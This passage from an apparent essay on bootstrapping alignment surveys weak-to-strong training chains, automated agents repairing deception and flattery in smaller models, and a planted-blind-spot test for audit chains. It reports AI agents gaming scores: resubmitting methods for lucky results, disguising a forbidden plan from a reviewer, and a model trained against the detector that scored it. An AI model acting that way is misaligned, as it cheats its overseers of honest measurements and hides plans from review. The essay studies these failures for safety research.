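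Among teachers with equal scores, the smaller ones taught better, so a teacher's own accuracy doesn't fully predict how well it teaches. The chains may have done poorly because the first expert had learned from problems with known answers, while each later teacher had learned only from the teacher before it. This can't be the full explanation, because the chess chain of Burns and colleagues had no fresh answers along the way and still gained. The chain results of Bao and colleagues also come from a handful of training runs with one family of models.

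Another of their findings resembles the misleading audit record. In some runs, the student's accuracy on test problems rose and then fell as training went on. In every such run, the teacher's score for the student kept rising while accuracy fell. A developer with no answer key would have kept training, thinking the student was still improving.

Theory also gives little reason to expect biases to disappear on their own. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a common method in which a biased strong model trains briefly on labels from a weak model with a different bias. Mixing two biased sources does not generally produce the right answer, however much data there is.

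All these chains passed on skill at tasks with known answers. None of the experiments measured whether a model asked for help when it should or was honest about its doubts. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a misaligned weak model could pass its misalignment to a stronger one, but its experiments did not test this.

### AIs that repair other AIs

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from Anthropic, is the closest thing to a real step of bootstrapping. In it, teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs, cheating on the stated goal of a task, and "concealing uncertainty", which means answering confidently instead of signalling what the model doesn't know.

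Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the scores, and tried again. The researchers rejected any method that made the model noticeably less capable. They scored each method on three to five tests and gave it credit only if it improved the results on all of them. They also kept a further test hidden from the agents.

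The best methods improved scores on the hidden test for all ten behaviours, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the tests whose scores the agents could see, the best method closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score for cheating and 82% for deception, but only 39% for concealing uncertainty and 26% for flattery. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. A company that used a single set of planted gaps to train its agent to ask for help might have the same problem.

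In a second study, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. On an index of general capability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of some 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

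Defenders of bootstrapping can fairly cite this as a weaker AI repairing its stronger successor with little downside, but it was only one small step. The researchers also used the same automated audit to guide the search and to measure the result, so the 65% comes from a model trained against the detector that scored it.

More importantly, the researchers chose all ten behaviours because somebody could already measure them. They acknowledge this and warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The hidden test for concealing uncertainty, for example, used science questions with known answers. Some of the other tests relied on an AI judge, so even these cases were not perfectly checkable. The study shows that AIs can remove a large share of the errors that auditors can find, but it gives no estimate of the simple model's c for errors that auditors can't find.

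Earlier projects were also limited to problems that can be scored. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and the success of some tricks for getting harmful answers from a model, all of which developers can test for. Anthropic also had agents work on weak-to-strong training itself and found that they outperformed human researchers. That problem can be scored because the experimenters have the correct answers and withhold them only from the student.

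Chen and colleagues describe two dangers for a long chain. Some failures may be too new or too minor in today's models for anyone to have written a test for them, yet become dangerous in a more capable successor. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempted repair takes much longer to evaluate. Alignment could then keep improving but fall behind capability, for which feedback is easier to get. Greenblatt is more hopeful in his essay for Redwood Research. He expects safety work to gain more from extra thinking, relative to computing power, than capability work does, so it may require fewer resources relative to capability work as AI labour becomes abundant.

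Monitors checked 1,601 attempts by the automated researchers and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, and in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. No cheating attempt became the reported method for any of the ten behaviours. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors found.

### Following one blind spot down a chain

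A developer could measure whether errors shrink or grow by planting a blind spot in one agent and tracking it through later generations. Suppose the software company trains an agent to ignore the danger of simultaneous edits, so that it misses 40% of the deferrals it should make on such changes. This agent audits its successor, which audits the next, and the engineers who help with the audits don't know about the blind spot. The company runs a second chain the same way but starts with an ordinary agent that misses 5%.

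The second chain shows how many misses would have appeared anyway. If the first chain's miss rate falls from 40% to 30% to 22% while the second's stays at 5%, the inherited part falls from 35 points to 25 to 17. Each generation passes on about 70% of the blind spot it received, so this error is dying out. Subtracting the second chain's miss rate from the first's removes s from the equation. The ratio of this difference from one generation to the next is then (1 − c) × g, which determines whether errors grow or shrink.

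The company could repeat the test with blind spots that are harder to notice and larger jumps in capability between generations. If the ratio stayed well below 1 throughout, errors that nobody had planted would probably shrink too. If it rose towards 1 as the blind spots became harder to notice, the company would have a reason to stop adding generations, even if its ordinary audits were finding fewer and fewer errors.
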